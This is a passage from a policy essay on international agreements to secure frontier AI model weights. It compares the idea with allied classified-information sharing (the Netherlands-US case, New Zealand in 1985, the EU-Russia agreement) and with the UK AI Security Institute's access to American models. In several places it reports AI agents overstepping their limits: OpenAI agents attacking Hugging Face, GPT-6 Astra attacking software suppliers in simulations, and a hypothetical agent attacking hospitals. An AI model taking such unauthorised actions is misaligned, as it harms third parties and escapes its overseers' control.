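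The system is more likely to work for an unreleased model, because a data centre or a team of evaluators can keep it off the internet. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the American agreements allow testing in classified environments, which already have security rules and people to enforce them. British evaluators could keep an American model in a similar environment.

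Evaluators have to protect such a system against both theft and the escape of an AI agent. On 1 October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced that it had changed how it secures its own evaluations and still had work to do. An American official deciding whether to send the institute a model would want to know what work remained.

An authority can also test defences directly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that government cybersecurity agencies attack developers' systems in realistic exercises, and that governments pilot security requirements before applying them generally. A failed break-in would be limited evidence of security, since a team with six weeks might fail where a foreign service with three years would succeed. But a successful one would stop the authority from mistakenly giving a favourable finding.

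### A finding both sides can read

The premise about communication is the easiest to satisfy. British and American testers already share much technical vocabulary. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement between the two countries' institutes to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 to share research findings and information on the abilities of frontier models, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

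The British and American bodies have also published joint results. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability. Cooperation was easy in this case because anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, so neither government had a secret to protect, and the result could not embarrass a developer from either country. A joint finding that an American company guarded its weights badly would be a much harder test of the partnership.

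Governments would still need to agree on what to measure. Developers apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a summary of the British committee's report. But allies solved a similar problem for clearances by agreeing on levels and a standard form, and they could do the same for AI.

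### Why a home state might overstate

AI differs most from the radar contract on the premise about honesty. The Dutch ministry owns the drawings, so it can stop sending them if it comes to doubt the American office. The American office wants to avoid this because its government benefits from Dutch orders and secrets, and it would gain little from overrating one plant in Ohio.

Storing weights abroad largely preserves this relationship. If British inspectors exaggerated the security of a data centre, the United States could use export controls to stop the developer from sending new models there. Britain would lose business and perhaps early access to the technology. The copies already in Britain would remain at risk, as would drawings already in Ohio. The main difference is that a company owns the weights. It may be more willing than its government to accept weak security in return for cheap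 electricity, so Washington would have to be ready to overrule it.

A security treaty for AI developers would reverse the governments' interests. If the United States promised the Netherlands that American developers met an agreed level of security, the Netherlands would want an accurate report, since its hospitals could suffer if someone stole a dangerous model. But it would have given the developers nothing that it could take back. The American government would have reasons to make its report look good. A favourable finding would help its companies keep foreign customers, spare them expensive repairs, and avoid alerting spies to weak security.

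*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) observes that a state that takes precautions alone may still face the same hazards from other states' AI, and will have weakened its own industry. Commercial rivalry therefore gives each party a stronger incentive to let its own developers fall short while the others comply.

When one party breaks a treaty, the others can often suspend their own promises. That usual response would not help much here either, because it would mean guarding their own developers' weights less carefully, which would mostly help thieves. Some parties would also have few duties to suspend. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes Britain, for example, as home to no major AI developer.

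A simple calculation shows how much depends on getting caught. Suppose a government considers only its own costs and benefits. It will report truthfully if

*p* × *L* > *G*,

where *G* is what it gains by overstating, *p* is the chance that others find out, and *L* is what it then loses. If repairing a weakness would delay a model and cost its developer $2 billion, and the chance of discovery is 10 percent, the loss must exceed $20 billion to make honesty the better choice. If the chance of discovery is 50 percent, a loss of just over $4 billion is enough. These numbers are invented, but a treaty that relied on each state's own inspectors and set no penalty would make both *p* and *L* small.

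Defenders of the treaty can rightly reply that the United States does not want foreign spies to steal American models either. American security would therefore probably be better than the calculation suggests. But a government that wants good security can still prefer to hide flaws. If its inspectors found a serious one, it would want to fix it before telling anyone, which might take months.

A better reply is that a democratic government does not fully control what outsiders learn. GAO published unflattering figures on DCSA's inspections even though both are part of the same government. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may dispute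 this in court, but an ally could learn about such incidents from the lawsuit even if federal officials preferred to say nothing. However, courts and auditors work slowly and might not discover a silent theft of weights.

### British evaluators and American models

The evaluators' case has precedent. Britain's AI Security Institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. It has worked alongside its American counterpart on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the institute says both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The American body has changed its name twice since 2023 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

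The two institutes have agreed to share access to models, but most of the models come from the American side because Britain has no comparable developers. This became a problem on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to the British institute, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not have it either, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

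Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold further models from the institute. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The official also said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

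Neither explanation involves a fault in the institute's own security, so even an excellent British report on its locks, networks and staff would not have changed the decision. The argument in four premises can show that the United States may safely send a model to Britain, but it doesn't oblige the United States to send one. Existing security agreements don't create that obligation either. The University of Surrey paper addresses this separate problem by proposing guarantees of access between governments.

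The premise about honesty holds fairly well here. September's events showed that the American side can withhold the next model, and the institute is of little use without new models to test, so it has strong reason to guard them well. But the same threat could tempt British officials to conceal a leak. An access agreement should therefore penalize hiding a loss much more heavily than reporting one.

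Dependence could also make evaluators reluctant to criticise a developer, although on 28 September, while its access was in doubt, the institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British committee would keep the institute separate from a new regulator with legal powers. This might reassure developers, although they would presumably expect the two bodies to talk to each other.

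Britain regained its access on 12 October. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, was blunter in September, when he called any British strategy that relied on the testing institute for more than two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The quick reversal weakens his argument somewhat, but the policy changed twice in about a month, which makes it hard to plan around.

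Evaluators could reduce the risk to the owner by not holding a copy of the weights. Many tests only require querying the model, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) includes a matrix that compares kinds of access with the risks they create. If the weights stayed on the developer's machines in California, British security would matter less, and the developer could cut off access at any time. But the evaluators would have to trust that they were querying the model the developer planned to release.

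### Making false reports riskier

Governments could make a security treaty more credible in two ways. Joint inspections and published results would make false reports more likely to be discovered. Hosting model weights in each other's countries, or making access to chips and models conditional on compliance, would increase what a government would lose if caught.

An ally's inspectors could join the home authority's team at the developer's sites, as Dutch assessors can already join some Pentagon assessments of Dutch companies. Under a treaty, however, each government should write its own finding instead of leaving the decision to one team leader, so that any disagreement is recorded.

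Published proposals for AI treaties would support such teams with technical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests measures such as keeping a model's weights inside one data centre. Developers may do this anyway to prevent theft, but according to the paper, the measures would have to be "internationally verifiable" and hold up against insiders. It also considers encrypting weights so that only certain chips can read them, but warns that those chips may not be secure enough. The measures are partly meant to establish where every copy of a model is, which other treaty rules might depend on.

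*Verifying International Agreements on AI* goes further, describing more than 20 ways to check whether developers follow agreed rules, arranged in six layers. One uses analogue sensors on chips to track the chips' computing. The proposal explains that testing only a company's public products would miss systems the company uses privately and reveal little about how it trained them. But the proposed methods mainly check what developers train and run. A sensor might detect an undeclared training run without showing that a disgruntled engineer could copy the weights. Inspectors would still have to ask who has access, and someone would have to vet those people.

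A developer may object that foreign inspectors would learn its trade secrets and pass them to a competitor in their own country. OpenAI accepted a related risk in November 2026, when it agreed to let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work with some of its internal resources, which can include model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. These organisations will mainly study how OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards work, and OpenAI selected them itself, so they can't replace government inspectors. But the arrangement weakens the claim that no outsider could safely be given such access. An allied team could include specialists whom both governments had vetted and who agreed not to work for a competitor for some years.

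Publishing results would cost much less. If each authority stated how many developers it had inspected, when, and how many repairs were overdue, employees and journalists could challenge figures that looked wrong. Recent practice has been discouraging. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a secondhand summary of a press report, says the American centre has stopped publishing its regular assessments, has no permanent director and reports informally to the White House. In January 2026, when an MP or peer asked whether the British institute had received the latest models from four American companies before release, the government would not give "a running commentary" on its testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

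Employees are especially important because they may know a report is false before any inspector does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that whistleblower programmes will be a key part of checking compliance with a treaty. Former employees told the British committee that contracts and the fear of losing money discourage staff from raising concerns. A treaty could require each party to protect people who report weak security to a foreign inspector, though governments that punish leaks of their own secrets might find this hard to accept.

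Hosting would give an ally something to withhold. If an American developer kept a working copy of its model in Britain, and the British authority could destroy the keys, the developer could lose its British site over a false American report. The treaty would then work more like storage abroad. But every extra copy gives thieves another target, which is a serious drawback. The threat of losing the site would be weak if the developer could easily serve its British customers from California. Hosting would also conflict with the proposal for a US-led partnership, which would put the computing clusters in the United States.

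The United States could make access to its chips and models conditional on good security, and the June letters showed that it can admit some foreign users while excluding others. That would help it enforce British promises about a data centre or a team of evaluators, but an ally that doubted an American promise would need leverage of its own, most obviously access to its market. The regulator that the British committee proposes could require independent verification of safety claims and block a model's release in Britain. If the regulator's powers covered the security of model weights, Britain could keep out any model whose developer refused inspection.

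Blocking a model would harm the ally's own companies and hospitals as well as the developer. It would not make the weights in California any safer, so it would be useful only as a threat. A developer might not fund a costly security programme to keep British customers alone, but it might do so to keep customers across a group of allies acting together. In late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement to let independent experts check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a compact in 2027. If the compact let each member's experts inspect the others' developers, and members blocked models that failed, allies would no longer have to rely on an American report alone.

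## What remains of the system without an alliance

Most security agreements are between friendly governments, but the G20 includes China and Russia as well as American allies, so a compact among its members would have to work between governments that spy on each other. How much of the system could work between rivals depends on why allies are willing to rely on each other, and on whether the agreements create that willingness or only make use of it.

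### Four parts of alliance trust

Trust between allies rests on at least four things:

- A shared adversary. In 1960 the Dutch and American governments both feared the Soviet Union, so neither stood to gain if the other's drawings reached Moscow.
- Long, repeated exchange. Each document that stays secret is some evidence that the next one will, and both sides expect to receive more.
- Independent intelligence about the partner. American officials ask their own agencies about a foreign security programme as well as asking the hosts.
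- The power to cut the partner off. The Dutch ministry can stop sending drawings.

Security agreements create little of this. They can't give two governments a common enemy, and no government promises in a treaty to let the other spy on it. Visits by experts provide some knowledge of the partner, but only what the host is willing to show. An agreement makes repeated exchange easier by settling the handling rules once, but one side must already want to send the first document. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 23 September 2013* (2013), for example, the EU sets up an agreement or a less formal arrangement only after the Council determines that there is a need to exchange classified information with an outside state.

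Cutting a partner off requires no treaty, but the threat only matters if the partner expects to receive something valuable.

The inequality *p* × *L* > *G*, which described a government tempted to overstate its developers' security, also applies to a government tempted to misuse a partner's secrets. A shared adversary reduces *G*, the gain from cheating. Independent intelligence raises *p*, the chance of discovery. A long-running exchange that the partner can end raises *L*, the loss if caught.

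Two pairs of governments could sign the same agreement and have very different incentives to keep it. As an invented example, suppose an ally expects 20 more years of exchange worth 10 units a year, and has a 30 percent chance of being caught if it cheats. Its expected loss from cheating is 60 units (0.3 × 200), so it is safe to share a secret with it if misusing that secret would gain it less than 60 units. Two rivals might expect only two years of exchange worth one unit a year, with a 10 percent chance of discovery. The expected loss is then 0.2 units (0.1 × 2), less than either could gain by misusing almost any useful secret.

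### New Zealand and the American ships

In 1985 the United States cut off a close ally, New Zealand, for reasons unrelated to its handling of secrets. David Lange's government had banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from New Zealand's ports. The US Navy never said whether a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, so the ban effectively shut out its entire fleet, according to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*. Washington tested the ban by sending the destroyer USS Buchanan, and New Zealand turned it away.

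The United States then cancelled exercises under ANZUS, its 1951 defence pact with Australia and New Zealand, and cut intelligence sharing. In the memorandum *Response to New Zealand Port Ban*, Secretary of State Shultz (1985) told President Reagan that New Zealand was still a friend but had changed the character of its military role in the alliance. He wrote that the United States was not seeking retribution, for example through economic sanctions. That December, a Defence Department official said more bluntly, "We want to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty," according to a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

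Accounts differ on how much intelligence New Zealand lost. The Wilson Center describes an end to all sharing, but Time's contemporary article *diplomacy a rise in the temperature* reported that Lange listed "some intelligence sharing" among the cuts. Lange was complaining about the cuts and had little reason to play them down, so a partial cut seems more likely. He also said the loss of military cooperation threatened New Zealand's ability to monitor the South Pacific.

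Three of the four parts of trust were still in place. The United States and New Zealand still opposed the Soviet Union, had worked together for decades, and knew each other well. The United States used the fourth part, its power to withhold, to enforce a different obligation. The quarrel may have helped the Soviet Union. According to the NZ Herald, the Australian cabinet heard that Moscow was using New Zealand's policies for propaganda, and it worried that the ban on US-sourced intelligence would bring new costs and threats for Australia. Originator control probably made this worse, since Australia could not pass American material to New Zealand to fill the gap.

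Lange did not give way. In June 1986 the United States said it would revoke its guarantee to defend New Zealand. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand* quoted Shultz as saying, "We part company as friends, but we part company." ADST, an association that records American diplomats' recollections, dates the end of the dispute to the Wellington Declaration of 2010. The United States lifted its ban on New Zealand warships at American bases in 2012.

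### Quarrels break sharing more visibly than leaks do

Herman Simm's spying in Estonia was about as bad as a security failure can get, yet Estonia remained in NATO. New Zealand lost much more without having had a comparable leak.

In September 2026, the White House decided to keep new American models from Britain's AI Security Institute. That decision resembles New Zealand's case more than Estonia's. Neither it nor the June letter on Anthropic's models was based on a finding that an ally's security was poor.

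These few cases probably exaggerate how often governments reduce sharing for political reasons. A government that wants to punish an ally has reason to announce it, while one that doubts an ally's security can quietly withhold documents. Security failures may therefore reduce sharing quite often without outsiders noticing. Still, an ally that relied on American assurances about AI developers could lose those assurances in a dispute over trade or military bases, even if both sides had kept their security promises.

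### The EU's agreement with Russia

The EU and Russia made a security agreement without an alliance. EU governments authorised the talks in November 2003. Bruxelles2's *The "secret defense" information exchange agreement with Russia finalized* (2009) reports that the text was ready just before the summer of 2008, but that the war between Russia and Georgia then delayed the signing. The two sides signed it in Rostov-on-Don on 1 June 2010, and it entered into force that September.

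Much of the agreement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision of 17 November 2009* (2009) would look familiar to a Dutch or American official. The recipient may use information only for the purposes the sender sets, and needs the sender's written consent to pass it on. Each side must immediately report any proven or suspected loss, investigate it and share the results. The two sides settle disputes by negotiation. Either can leave on six months' notice, but must keep protecting the information it has already received.

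The agreement also matches the two sides' markings, which a translator could easily get wrong:

| Russian marking | Literal meaning | EU equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| ДЛЯ СЛУЖЕБНОГО ПОЛЬЗОВАНИЯ | For official use | RESTRICTED |
| СЕКРЕТНО | Secret | CONFIDENTIAL |
| СОВЕРШЕННО СЕКРЕТНО | Completely secret | SECRET |

The agreement has no equivalent to the EU's TOP SECRET level and contains no provisions on contractors or facility clearances. Unless the sender agreed otherwise, classified information could go only to Russian government bodies and to the EU's institutions and member states. A Russian company could not have used the agreement to win a contract like the Dutch radar contract.

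Each side clears its own officials under its own laws, as allies do. Russia's domestic security and counterintelligence agency, the Federal Security Service (FSB), coordinates the arrangements on the Russian side and confirms how Russia protects EU secrets. The EU would have been relying on an agency with good reason to spy on it, although it is not unusual for an intelligence service to have this job. A Dutch one vouches for Dutch companies.

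The checks are modest. The two sides' security authorities may exchange their regulations and visit each other by mutual consent to judge whether the measures work. They must also set up a "technical arrangement" in which each describes in writing how it handles, stores, copies, sends and destroys secrets, and then confirm in writing that the protection is acceptable to both.

Officials seem to have got stuck at this step. The Council of the EU's lists of such agreements described talks on the arrangements with Russia as "ongoing" in March 2013 and again in 2014, and called them "pending" in 2017. They were still pending in December 2019, according to the Council's *Exchange of EU classified information (EUCI) with third States and international organisations* (2019), which adds that the EU could not exchange classified information with Russia "on a systematic basis". By then the agreement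 had been in force for more than nine years. The EU could still have released individual documents under an exceptional procedure, but the lists don't show whether it did. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 makes any serious use of the agreement since then very unlikely.

The lists include no reason for the delay. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 can't fully explain it, because the talks had already gone on for two and a half years by March 2013. Perhaps neither side wanted to tell the other how it guarded its documents, or neither had much to send.

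Delay alone does not prove distrust. EU governments approved talks with Canada in October 2003, a month before they approved talks with Russia, and systematic exchange with Canada still had not begun by December 2019. But by then the two sides had agreed their implementing arrangements and inspected each other. The list shows neither step for Russia.

### Can limited exchange build trust?

One view is that rivals should start by sharing information that would do little harm if it leaked. Officials on each side would learn whom to call and how the other side behaves, and a record of kept promises would make the next step less risky. In terms of the inequality, even a small flow of useful information gives each side something to lose. The opposing view is that governments exchange secrets only after deciding to cooperate, so a growing exchange is a sign of trust and does little to produce it.

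The EU's experience with other partners gives some support to both. In December 2019 it had working agreements with 12 states:

| Highest level of EU information | States, with the year of the latest EU inspection listed |
|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | Australia (2010), Norway (2014), United States (2007) |
| SECRET | Israel (2009), Liechtenstein (2010), North Macedonia (2008), Switzerland (2008) |
| CONFIDENTIAL | Iceland (2019) |
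| RESTRICTED | Bosnia and Herzegovina (2010), Montenegro (2011), Serbia (2018), Ukraine (2005) |

A military alliance is clearly not necessary, since neutral Switzerland could receive more sensitive EU information than Iceland, a NATO member. But the EU wanted to work with all these states, and none was a rival in the way Russia was.

None of these 12 limits changed between March 2013 and December 2019, although some should have risen if successful exchange steadily built trust. Montenegro stayed at RESTRICTED even after it joined NATO in 2017. One reason may be that the EU had not repeated the assessment visits that help set the limits. Its latest inspection of Montenegro was in March 2011.

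Exchange did expand for joint tasks in which the EU needed its partners to have the information. Ukraine began receiving RESTRICTED information in 2007, and in 2010 the Council's security committee allowed it CONFIDENTIAL information for Atalanta, the EU's naval operation against Somali pirates. Montenegro got a similar exception for joint operations in 2013, about two years after its exchanges began. A good record may have helped both countries, but Serbia had no such record when it received its exception in February 2013, three weeks before its regular exchange started.

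The old inspection dates also show how much partners can rely on habit instead of checking. By December 2019 the latest listed EU inspection of the United States was more than 12 years old, yet the United States could still receive TOP SECRET information. NATO, by contrast, requires surveys of non-members at least every two years. EU officials presumably thought they knew enough about American security from other contacts.

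Exchange therefore probably builds trust that a partner can protect documents. It does much less to assure a government that the partner's interests will stay the same, as New Zealand found. Two rivals could exchange warnings successfully for years and still have no reason to share anything that would help the other in a conflict.

### What the United States and China could use

American and Chinese officials would start with a poor history, including the break-ins at transport and Navy contractors that American officials blamed on China. An AI security agreement between the two countries could not rely on each wanting to protect the other's secrets.

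| Part of the allied system | Could it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Named authorities | Yes, if each office can answer quickly and reach the developers |
| Agreed levels | Yes, for ranking how serious an incident is |
| Incident notice | Yes, for harm that both governments want to stop |
| Written descriptions of safeguards | Only in general terms |
| Visits by consent | Perhaps, to sites the host is willing to show |
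| Acceptance of the other's clearances | No |

Named authorities are useful even between enemies, because a warning sent to a general address can go unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in did. Choosing the authority would be harder, because the Chinese office with the most power over a developer's security might belong to the Ministry of State Security, which American officials accuse of stealing files. A civilian office would be less alarming but might not learn of a theft in time.

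Because the two governments would not be exchanging classified documents, they could agree on a few grades of incident instead of comparing classification markings. The lowest grade might be a failed attempt to steal model weights, and the highest an AI agent still attacking foreign hospitals. Each grade would have a deadline for notifying the other government, so officials would not have to guess what the other side considered serious.

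Notice works best when silence could cause a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick message could prevent retaliation, and Washington would gain nothing by staying silent. However, a government could also use such a message to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident, so the recipient would want the developer's records of what the agent had been told to do. The sender would have to decide in advance how much to hand over.

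Warning China is harder when model weights have been stolen. If a criminal gang copied an American model that was good at finding software flaws, Chinese hospitals would be at risk too. But Chinese intelligence would learn from a full warning that a copy was in circulation, and perhaps who had it. A narrower warning could list the flaws that need fixing and leave out how the thieves got in and where the weights had gone. If Washington suspected the Chinese state of the theft, it would probably send no warning.

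Allies' acceptance of each other's clearances would not carry over, because a clearance is partly a judgment that someone is loyal to the country granting it. The United States can rely on a Dutch clearance because loyalty to the Netherlands rarely means harming the United States. A Chinese clearance would show that Beijing considered an engineer loyal to China, which is what would worry an American developer. A clearance for a Chinese company would have the same problem, even if the investigation behind it was thorough and honest.

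The United States and China would therefore need evidence that does not depend on the other side's opinion of its own people. Published inspection figures would help, but American audits and court cases reveal much more than Beijing would probably disclose in return. Chips could also provide remote attestation, which an inspector from any country can check. But the inspector must still trust whoever designed and made the chip, and if that is an American company, Chinese officials would want to know whether it had left a backdoor for American intelligence.
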